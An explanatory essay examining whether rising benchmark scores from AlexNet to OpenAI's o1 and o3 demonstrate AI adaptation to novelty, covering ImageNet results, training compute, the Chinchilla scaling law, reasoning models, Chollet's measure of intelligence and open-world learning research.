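# From AlexNet to o1 and o3: whether rising benchmark scores show that AI can adapt to novelty

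## The claim, and what grew between AlexNet and o3

AlexNet is an image-recognition system that three researchers at the University of Toronto entered in a public contest in 2012. o1 and o3 are language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in 2024 and 2025. In the years between, developers increased the computation used to train a leading AI system by a factor of tens of millions. Scores on the field's standard tests also rose, in several cases until the test could no longer measure improvement.

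Some researchers think that benchmark scores make AI systems look more capable than they are. They argue that scores rose as the systems grew in scale, but that these scores do not measure adaptation to novelty, and that the systems are still weak at it despite their growth. Adaptation to novelty is the ability to perform well, after little experience, on a task that neither the system's training nor its developers prepared it for.

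Nobody seems to hold the whole claim in exactly this form. The first part is widely accepted, and the AlexNet team more or less predicted it. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) wrote that all their experiments pointed to better results if one simply waited for faster processors and bigger datasets. On the second part, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) argue in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of tests for systems that handle images, that high scores on ageing benchmarks often hide fundamental weaknesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), writing as philosophers of science, claim less in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that a score measures at best how a model performs on one dataset and one problem, and that anyone who concludes more must supply and defend further assumptions.

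The third part comes from people who doubt that scaling is enough, where scaling means raising performance by using more computation, data or parameters while leaving the method largely unchanged. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has said that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and later a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an age of research. Yuan Cao, formerly of Google DeepMind, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has some holes. All three views appear in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, and LeCun and Cao have both founded companies to pursue an alternative. According to the same article, though, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

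A reader can accept the second part and reject the third. The second even rules out some possible evidence for the third: if benchmark scores do not measure adaptation, neither low nor high scores on ordinary benchmarks can show whether a system can adapt. The third part therefore needs evidence from tests built to measure adaptation. It is also the part in real dispute, because later systems have passed most of the tests that o3 failed.

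### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka break it into four components: a problem that specifies what the system has to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The system has to name the digit, and its score is the share of evaluation images it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the top systems score so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish them.

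In symbols, the error of a model f on n evaluation items is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's answer. On MNIST the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so R̂ is the fraction of mistakes.

Usually, though, we want to know the expected error R(f), the average penalty over everything the same source could produce, rather than the error on those particular n items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow the error on the n items to stand in for R(f). The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, but some version has to hold.

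When it does hold, a rising score is good evidence that a model would do better on new examples of the same kind. A model that improves on MNIST would also do better on more digits from the same sorts of writer, scanned in the same way, but we can't tell from the score whether it would do better on digits chalked on a wall. The same limit applies to every score below.

### AlexNet and the fall in ImageNet error

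ImageNet is a dataset of over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories, with labels by paid online workers. From 2010 its makers ran an annual contest on a subset of it: 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, the contest mattered as much as the data, because every group trained on the same images and faced the same hidden test set. The usual measure was top-5 error. A system offers five labels for each image, and it errs if the correct one is not among them. (Five guesses are a reasonable allowance when a photograph may contain a dog, a ball and a sofa, and only one of them is the official answer.)

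AlexNet, which entered the 2012 contest under the team name SuperVision, was a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. The calculations are done by units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by a set of weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In AlexNet this function was max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, most of them weights.

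The weights start as small random numbers, so an untrained network guesses. Training means showing it an image, comparing its output with the correct label, working out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusting it accordingly. The Toronto team went through the 1.2 million training images roughly 90 times, updating the weights after every 128 images, for a total of about 840,000 updates.

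Most computer vision systems in 2012 started from features that people had designed by hand, such as descriptors of local edges and textures. The second-place entry in that year's ImageNet competition added up the scores of several classifiers built on such features. AlexNet started from raw pixel values. Its first layer slid 96 small filters across the image, and after training many of them responded to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour, although nobody had programmed the filters to detect either.

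None of the ingredients was wholly new. Researchers had studied networks with many layers since the 1980s, with disappointing results, and Krizhevsky and colleagues came to think that the networks had lacked labelled data and, above all, computation. They gave AlexNet more of both, and trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors, video-game chips that carry out many simple operations at once. The network was too large for one chip's memory, so they put half on each. To help stop it from memorising its training images, they trained it on random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though with a great deal of repetition. They also switched off half of the units at random in some layers at each step, so that no unit could rely on any other being present.

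According to ImageNet's official results, SuperVision had a top-5 error of 15.315% and the runner-up 26.172%. The difference is 10.857 points, which later accounts often give as 10.8. SuperVision's result also contains a small experiment in scaling. A single network of the standard design had an error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced it to 16.4%. The winning 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the entire ImageNet release of autumn 2011, about 15 million images. With only the contest's own training images, the five networks led the runner-up by 9.75 points, and one network alone led by about eight.

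*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, calls 2012 a turning point. By 2013, the vast majority of entries used deep networks of the same family as AlexNet. The figures below combine its results with those in *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
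| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% (16.4% with the contest's data only) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

In three years, the winning error fell by more than three quarters. Scale explains less of this than one might think. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2015 winner, which came from Microsoft. It starts from the observation that adding layers to a network could make it worse. An 18-layer network of ordinary design picked the wrong label as its first choice for 27.94% of validation images, and a 34-layer one did so for 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on the images it had trained on, so the problem was not that it had memorised them.

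This is odd, because the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and had the extra layers pass their input along unchanged, but training failed to find that solution. Kaiming He and colleagues made it easy to find. A block of layers ordinarily has to learn some function H(x) of its input x. They had it learn only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, then added x back at the end. If a block has nothing useful to contribute, it now only has to output zero. The change added no parameters, and with it the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one, with an error rate of 25.03% against 27.88%. Their 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion operations per image, against 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a leading network from the previous year with far fewer layers.

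So the better system took less computation to run. This doesn't refute the first part of the claim, since all of these networks were far larger than any from before 2012. But growth alone doesn't explain the higher scores, because some of the rise came from ideas that let systems benefit from being larger.

The organisers had also tested people on the same task. In their 2014 study, a person who had practised on the validation images made errors on 5.1% of a sample of 1,500 test images, while a second annotator's error was 12.0%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error of 4.94%, which the researchers believed was the first published result below the 5.1% human figure. Many human errors came from not knowing that a category existed or from fine distinctions, such as those among 120 breeds of dog, where a machine has an obvious advantage. The paper cautioned that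 the result did not show that machine vision outperforms human vision at recognising objects in general.

The record holders expressed that caution when they set the record. By 2017 the winning error was under 2.5% and the organisers retired the classification contest. But accuracy dropped when researchers later collected a new test set of photographs by the original procedure.

### The growth in training compute

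Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Running one image through AlexNet takes about 1.43 billion operations, and calculating the corrections to the weights takes roughly twice that, for a total of about 4.3 billion. Over 90 passes through 1.2 million images, this comes to an estimated 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI lists 4.7 × 10¹⁷ in its public database of AI models.

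Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 million times as much as AlexNet. OpenAI has not published the figure. Training GPT-4 on the Toronto team's two graphics cards, at the speed they achieved, would take roughly 670,000 years. Epoch AI (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, found that training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010 to 2024. From AlexNet to GPT-4, it grew slightly faster, by a factor of just over five each year.

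Unlike AlexNet, GPT-4 is a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats. It is trained much as AlexNet was, except that nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is whichever token came next in the document. This made it possible to train on a large part of the internet and on digitised books. "Transformer" reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. GPT-3 is nearly 3,000 times the size of AlexNet.

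Language models of this family are also built on the transformer, a different internal design from AlexNet's that a team at Google introduced in 2017. "Scaling" in the strict sense therefore describes some parts of the period better than others. The same article quotes Sutskever dividing the period into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. If he is right, methods and computing power changed together for about two thirds of the time between AlexNet and o3, and it is hard to say how much of the progress on benchmarks either would have produced alone.

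### What the scaling law predicts

For the age of scaling proper there is a formula. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looked for a rule that would fit the outcomes. Their paper is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, though most people know it by the name of the model that came out of it, Chinchilla. The rule is

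L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text that it did not train on. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other five symbols are constants, which the researchers estimated from their 400 models: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

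E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text, and it shrinks as D grows.

Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. The size term is 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or about 0.05, and the data term is 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or about 0.25. The predicted loss is therefore 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the data term, which suggests that Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. So DeepMind built Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and nearly five times the text (1.4 trillion tokens), using about the same training compute. Its size term is about 0.08 and its data term about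 0.16, which gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

On a geometric average, Gopher gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.6% (a loss of 1.99), and Chinchilla gives it 14.4% (a loss of 1.94). A model with unlimited size and data would give it 18.5%. An enormous amount of money has gone into these last few percentage points, and each further gain takes more text than the one before. Because β is only 0.28, halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

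The formula's exact constants are uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted it using data read off the original paper's graphs and got a floor of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their fit has the same general shape, with loss falling predictably as model size and data increase, but with diminishing returns.

The loss L is an expected error of the kind that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, with a different penalty and a different source of items. The law predicts the average loss over text like the training text. It has no term for success on a new kind of task, and a model could fail badly at every such task without much effect on L. Suppose that one token in 10,000 belongs to a kind of problem the model has never seen, and that its loss on those tokens is higher by 10, a very large increase. The average rises by only 0.001, so training that made the model good at the new problem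 would barely change L.

Defenders of scaling can fairly reply that lower loss has in practice gone along with higher scores on all sorts of tests. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark its makers tried, including a gain of more than seven points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects. This pattern is a large part of why companies kept scaling, but the formula neither contains nor explains it. How widely the pattern holds depends on how much the tests differed from the training text, and exam questions in well-known subjects don't differ very much.

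### o1, o3 and the second thing to scale

According to a 2025 IEEE Spectrum article, people in the industry had begun to say by late 2024 that making models larger was bringing smaller benefits. The weak reception of GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, strengthened that impression. Attention moved to another way of using computation.

Researchers at Google had found that language models did much better on mathematics and logic problems if the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called "chain of thought". This might help because a language model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token, roughly two operations per parameter. If the first token of its reply has to be the answer, the model does only one round of calculation on the problem. If it first writes 5,000 tokens of working, it does 5,000 rounds, and each can build on the tokens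 already written.

OpenAI's o1 learned the trick through training. It was an early reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI has not published its method, but the general procedure is well known. Developers start with an ordinary language model and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model writes many different chains of reasoning for each problem, the program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of chain that led to correct answers more likely. No one has to write worked solutions. Over many rounds, the models learn to break problems into smaller ones and to go back and correct earlier steps. A Stanford researcher in the IEEE Spectrum article likens these habits to human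 strategies.

After this, developers could scale two more things. They could use more compute for reinforcement learning, which is part of training, and more test-time compute, which is the computation a trained model uses to answer a problem. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 page that introduced o1, OpenAI showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising with both. The horizontal axes of its graphs were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation.

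The same page illustrates test-time compute with o1's results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93% when it made 1,000 attempts and a learned scoring function chose among them. The model's weights were identical in all three cases, and all of the improvement came from more computation at the time of answering. Because the weights don't change, such a system keeps nothing it learned from one problem when it starts the next.

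The launch scores below come from that page and from OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (April 2025). GPT-4o was OpenAI's main general-purpose model when o1 appeared, and it had no comparable training in long reasoning.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 (September 2024) | o3 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 12% | 74% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.6% | 77.3% | 83.3% |
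| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 808 | 1673 | 2706 |

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, hard enough that specialists often miss them. Codeforces is a website for programming contests, and its ratings work like those in chess. A rating of 808 put GPT-4o at about the 11th percentile of human competitors, and 1673 put o1 at the 89th. The AIME and GPQA Diamond scores in the o3 column are lower than the 96.7% and 87.7% that OpenAI announced in December 2024 for an earlier version of the model. That announcement also included a result on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which drew more attention than either score. The Codeforces rating for o3 is not strictly comparable with those for GPT-4o and o1, because o3 could execute code during its runs.

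Leading models now score above 90% on AIME and GPQA Diamond, so both benchmarks are saturated, while a Codeforces rating has no fixed maximum. At the end of 2025, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj were already writing that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and similar models were rapidly saturating reasoning benchmarks.

Still, the AIME score rose sixfold from GPT-4o to o1, in a single generation. OpenAI also had PhD-level experts answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70%, below o1. The company qualified this comparison much as the image researchers had qualified theirs nine years earlier. It said that o1 was better at some problems that a person with a doctorate would be expected to solve, but that this did not make it more capable than such a person in every respect.

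Reasoning models call for particular caution because this kind of reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can check. Developers have therefore trained the models mainly on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, as Michael Saxon of the University of California, Santa Barbara, points out in the IEEE Spectrum article. Two of the three tests in the table cover mathematics and code, so they show how well the training worked on the types of problems it used. Saxon also found that on deliberately easy tasks, reasoning models used far more tokens than conventional ones to reach a correct answer, and sometimes did worse.

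Martha Lewis of the University of Amsterdam tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on analogy puzzles. The models did about as well as people on the standard versions but far worse than people on new variants, probably because their training text included problems like the standard ones. She acknowledged that reasoning models, with their new training, might do better on unfamiliar problems.

*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an early indication from a different sort of task. It tested GPT-4 and o1-preview, the first public version of o1, on planning the actions of imaginary robots under strict rules. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 40% of the problems and o1-preview for all of them. In Tyreworld, another of the six settings, GPT-4 solved 10% and o1-preview 100%.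 Neither model solved any problems in three of the others. In one of these, which involves painting floor tiles, GPT-4 mostly broke the rules by painting the tile the robot was standing on, while o1-preview sometimes detected this error and started again, but then made a different one.

The researchers then replaced the names of the actions with arbitrary symbols. This left the logic of each problem unchanged, so it should not have affected a planner that worked only from the stated rules. o1-preview did clearly worse. The researchers call the work a pilot study and used only about ten problems in each setting, so the size of the drop means little. o1-preview still solved some of the harder problems in this form, while the older GPT-4 failed all of them.

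## What it means to adapt to novelty

Wang and colleagues replaced the names of actions with arbitrary symbols, which made the problems they gave o1-preview look unfamiliar but left the logic unchanged. Whether such a change makes a problem novel depends on what "novel" means. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, took up that question to work out how to measure intelligence in machines. Other researchers, several connected with a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, came to it while asking how a robot or vehicle can keep working after its surroundings change.

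### How to buy skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that high skill at a task doesn't show intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task, which Chollet calls "priors", or by giving it more training data, which he calls "experience".

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, owed its skill to priors. In the 1970s many researchers had expected that a program would need planning, learning and most of the rest of human reasoning to become chess champion, so building one would mean building those abilities too. Deep Blue won without them, by searching through possible moves, and neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it was much use beyond similar board games. Chess skill is better evidence of general ability in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess,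 and a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also help in learning other things.

Chollet illustrates gaining skill through data with a lookup table that pairs situations in a video game with good moves. If a situation isn't listed, the program uses the move for the nearest one that is. With enough entries, it can play any game for which developers can generate unlimited data. Adding entries improves its play but doesn't change how it handles an unlisted situation. Chollet thought that OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, was a real example of much the same thing. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a version of the game restricted to 16 of more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

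A system with a lot of training data may still be able to adapt. Chollet allowed that methods derived from those of 2019 might one day generalize better, but he argued that winning at Dota 2 wouldn't show that they did.

### Levels of generalization

Chollet defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and he distinguishes several degrees of it. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game shows no generalization, because no situation can arise that its programmer didn't provide for.

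Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a kind the system has seen many times. A classifier trained on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs shows this ability when it correctly labels a new one. Chollet describes this as adaptation to "known unknowns". AlexNet's score on ImageNet measures this kind of generalization.

Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. A domestic robot that could make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen would have this ability. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, the only examples Chollet knew of were humans and possibly some other species.

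These levels don't specify whose past experience determines whether a situation is new. In statistics, usually only the system's experience counts, so an image is new if it wasn't in the training set. Under what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, a situation is new only if neither the system nor its developers have encountered it before. Suppose an engineer reads an item from an intelligence test, works out the answer, and writes a program that produces it. Even though the program has never processed that item, it isn't new by Chollet's definition because the engineer has already solved it. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, and Chollet credits its programmer.

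A test of adaptation therefore has to keep its tasks hidden from the developers as well as from their systems. Chollet tried to do this with ARC, a set of puzzles he published with the paper. Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't help if developers know what the tasks are. Generating new levels of a video game doesn't help either if developers have the program that generates them, because they can train on as many levels as they like.

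### Skill per unit of information

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, each task contributes

score = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over many tasks, weights each task by how much we value it, and allows for the different courses that training might take. It defines priors, experience and difficulty in terms of the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and H(S) its length. Priors are the share of S that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience is the total relevant information that is new to the system at each step of practice, divided by H(S).

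Generalization difficulty is

GD = H(S | T, system) / H(S)

Here T is the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice, and the numerator is the length of the shortest program that would produce S, given T and the system's initial state. (Chollet defines GD in words as the share of S that T and the system explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) If T also works in the test, GD is zero and the task requires no adaptation.

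One of Chollet's examples shows how the two programs can differ. A system has to label points on a line, and it has seen that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. But that program is longer, and it does no better than the simple rule on the two points the system has already seen.

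Suppose two systems learn the same new card game and both end up winning 90% of the time. The generalization difficulty is 0.4, each system's priors are 0.1, and each practice game supplies 0.05 of new, relevant information. System A needs 18 games to reach this level and System B needs 98, so their experience comes to 0.9 and 4.9.

A: 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.36

B: 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.072

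Both systems would score 90% on an ordinary benchmark, but A scores five times as high as B on Chollet's measure. B's experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need the same information several times, and each repetition counts until the system has absorbed it. (In reality, B's extra games would probably also lower the generalization difficulty, because B would have practiced more of the situations it could face.) If developers had written a winning strategy into a third system, it would also win 90% of its games. But its initial state would already contain the solution, so its generalization difficulty and its score would both be 0.

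Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet thinks it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He offers his definition as a useful one, not the only correct one. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though he finds it hard to deny that this efficiency is a manifestation of it. We can ask whether a system can adapt without settling that question, as long as we know at least roughly how much prior knowledge and experience the system had.

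### When the world changes and the goal doesn't

Research on open-world learning takes a system that already does its job well and changes the conditions. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, imagines an unmanned underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters an unfamiliar region. Strange kelp fouls its propellers, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. Without being told that anything has changed, the vehicle must use limited experience to detect when the change occurred and revise its knowledge quickly enough to continue its mission.

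Langley divides the work among four components. One performs the task, one monitors it by comparing observations with expectations, one diagnoses the cause of any mismatch, and one repairs the piece of knowledge responsible. Diagnosis matters because different causes can produce the same symptom. If the vehicle keeps veering to the right, the cause may be a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and the repair for one won't fix the other. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal et al., 2024) describes a similar sequence of detecting, characterizing and adapting to structurally unexpected changes.

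The same idea applies to software. A language model that operates a computer through typed commands may succeed at a task by saving its output in a certain folder, on the unstated assumption that it can write there. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines a novelty as a change, such as making the folder read-only, that breaks such an assumption but leaves the goal unchanged and achievable. The system adapts if it revises its strategy and completes the original task. The paper compares success rates with and without the change.

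This makes novelty relative to an agent and a task, since the same change would be irrelevant to a system that never used the folder. *NovPhy* (2023), which introduces a test of physical reasoning, reports a similar definition from SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme, where a novel situation is one that violates assumptions in an agent's model of the world. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, put the relativity into mathematical form. They measure how dissimilar a state of the world is from the states that the agent has experienced, counting only differences that bear on the task. Beyond a chosen threshold, the state is novel. They then measure separately how much the agent's response cost it:

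regret = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*)

where ℓ is the loss, w is the state of the world, a is what the agent did, and a* is the best thing it could have done.

A system can perform well in a novel situation without adapting to it. In CartPole, a standard simulation, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Boult and colleagues changed the strength of the push while the agent kept using the old value to predict the cart's motion. Its predictions got worse, but it balanced the pole just as well as long as the change stayed within reasonable limits. Changing gravity didn't affect its performance either. A test therefore measures adaptation only if the change makes the old strategy fail.

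The timing of the measurement also matters. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes an experiment in a simple grid world, where an agent has to pick up a key and open a door. Only the yellow key works for the first five million training steps, and then only the blue one does. Convergence efficiency is the rate of learning before the switch, and adaptive efficiency is the rate of relearning after it. A single score at the end of ordinary training would not measure adaptive efficiency.

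Some researchers prefer to define novelty without reference to an agent. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) treats it as a difference between two environments, on the grounds that two agents can't face the "same" novelty, in the agent-relative sense, unless their prior experience is identical. This makes language models hard to compare, because their training data differ and are mostly secret. But defining novelty by environments alone is worse for judging whether a system can adapt to it, because the definition doesn't distinguish a system that has practised in both environments from one that hasn't.

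Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, connects this research with Chollet's concern about skill. Xu argues that evaluating intelligence requires a fully open world, because a partially open one risks turning attention back to problem-specific skills.

The idea of adaptation to novelty combines Chollet's limits on experience and on developers' preparation with the changed conditions that open-world research adds. Open-world research also provides a way to tell whether a failure lies in detection, diagnosis or repair.

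### Abilities that resemble adaptation

Difficulty and novelty are different things. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for most people, but it is not novel. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would say that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The question is easy, but it differs from the trick version found all over the internet, which has one kilo of each. Chollet uses this example in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, to argue that whether a language model can solve a problem depends on how familiar the problem is and not at all on how complex it is. He is right to separate difficulty from novelty, but his claim is too strong as a description of today's models.

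A novelty can make a task easier. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (Nikonova, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduced 12 changes into a copy of the video game Angry Birds and predicted the difficulty of each by comparing the solutions that randomly acting agents found before and after the change. Agents designed to deal with novelty passed about 39% of levels after changes rated easy or medium, and 22% after those rated hard. After one change, their pass rate rose by 20 percentage points.

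A system with broad knowledge has less adapting to do. A traveller who already speaks Portuguese will manage in Lisbon sooner than a gifted linguist who doesn't, but we can't infer from this which of them learns languages faster. Benchmarks like MMLU mostly measure breadth of knowledge. Breadth may be all that matters to someone who just wants correct answers.

Robustness to noise is closer to adaptation, but it concerns variation that the designers expected. Engineers build a drone's controller to correct for ordinary gusts of wind. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) describes a drone over the Amazon rainforest that tangles a rotor in an airborne spider's web. Until the web is gone, the drone's usual commands will have different effects, and averaging over more observations won't help. *NovGrid* (2022), which introduces a set of grid-world tests, similarly distinguishes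 outliers, which are exceptions to an expected distribution, from novelties, which change the distribution.

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning after its developers deploy it. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) proposes a design in which a system characterizes each novelty it meets, responds to it, and can ask people for the correct answers it needs for further training. A system could still adapt without such a design. For example, it might learn a new game during one conversation and play it well, but retain nothing of it the next day. Chollet's basic formalism permits this, because it resets the system before each new task. Langley, however, requires long-term learning rather than short-term adjustment, since the changes he has in mind are lasting. Both abilities are useful, but a test that resets the system after every problem can measure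 only the short-term kind. Researchers also dispute whether a system with fixed weights can adapt at all.

Adaptation also does not require invention. Someone who learns chess in an afternoon adapts to centuries-old rules without adding anything new to the game. An inventor may produce an original idea by drawing on thirty years of experience in one field.

### Hard cases

Suppose a chess tournament introduces a rule that pawns may also capture straight ahead. If a programmer adds the rule to a chess program and the program then plays well, the programmer has done the adapting. If the program can read the rule and apply its existing search to it, the program has handled a condition that nobody prepared it for, though it may misjudge positions that the rule has made more dangerous. The clearest case of adaptation would be a program that isn't given the rule, detects that pawns are capturing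 in an unexpected way, works out what has changed, and is playing as well as before within a few games. If it needs millions more games, it has retrained, and the result is little evidence that it can adapt.

Chollet proposes taking a system trained on one game and testing it on variants that its developers don't know about. Its score would depend on how much experience it needed to reach a set level of skill, adjusted for how much each variant differs from the original. As a simpler version, he suggests giving a Dota 2 system characters it has never played. A strong human player can use a new character at a high level on the first try.

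A new puzzle of a familiar kind is not necessarily novel. A new sudoku has different numbers but the same rules, so the usual methods still work and solving it takes only local generalization. An ARC puzzle also has a familiar format, but the solver has to infer the rule from a few examples, which can test adaptation, at least at first. After enough practice, an apparently new rule may be a combination of two that the system has already seen, so the same puzzle could require adaptation from one system and little more than recall from another.

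Developers can deliberately make a test less novel to a system by generating similar puzzles for practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of a 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to score 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles. The test puzzles were hidden, so the winners couldn't have trained on the answers, but they had prepared extensively for puzzles of that type. In Chollet's formula, this practice raises experience and probably lowers generalization difficulty, so their 24% is weaker evidence of adaptation than the same score without practice. How much weaker depends on how closely the practice puzzles resembled the test, which can't be determined from the score. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that the result confirms that reasoning remains bound to knowledge. That conclusion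 seems too strong to draw from one competition with tight limits on computing power. Even after practice, a system may still have to combine the rules it has practised in ways that none of its examples showed.

Nobody can give a system the proof of an open conjecture in advance, because nobody knows it. Suppose a system proves one by a long sequence of known techniques. The proof is new to mathematics and may have been extremely hard to find, so it is strong evidence of skill. But if the system already had all the techniques and only needed to find the right order, it may not have had to learn anything. The proof is evidence of adaptation only to the extent that the system had to form a new concept or method, or learn quickly from failed attempts.

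Chollet's formula handles theorem proving badly because it measures the length of programs and ignores how long they take to run. A short program can check every possible proof in order of length, and with unlimited time it would find a proof of any theorem that has one. The formula therefore gives theorem proving almost no generalization difficulty, even if the search would take far too long to be practical. A proof found through enormous amounts of computation also scores the same as one found through a few well-chosen attempts. Chollet suggests that computational efficiency could be added to the definition.

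### Whether anything is wholly new

One could object that no task is wholly new, since any puzzle involves shapes, quantities or causes that the solver has met before. People also come prepared, because evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years and adults have decades of experience. Perhaps people only seem to adapt from a few examples because this preparation is ignored, while a language model's training data are counted against it.

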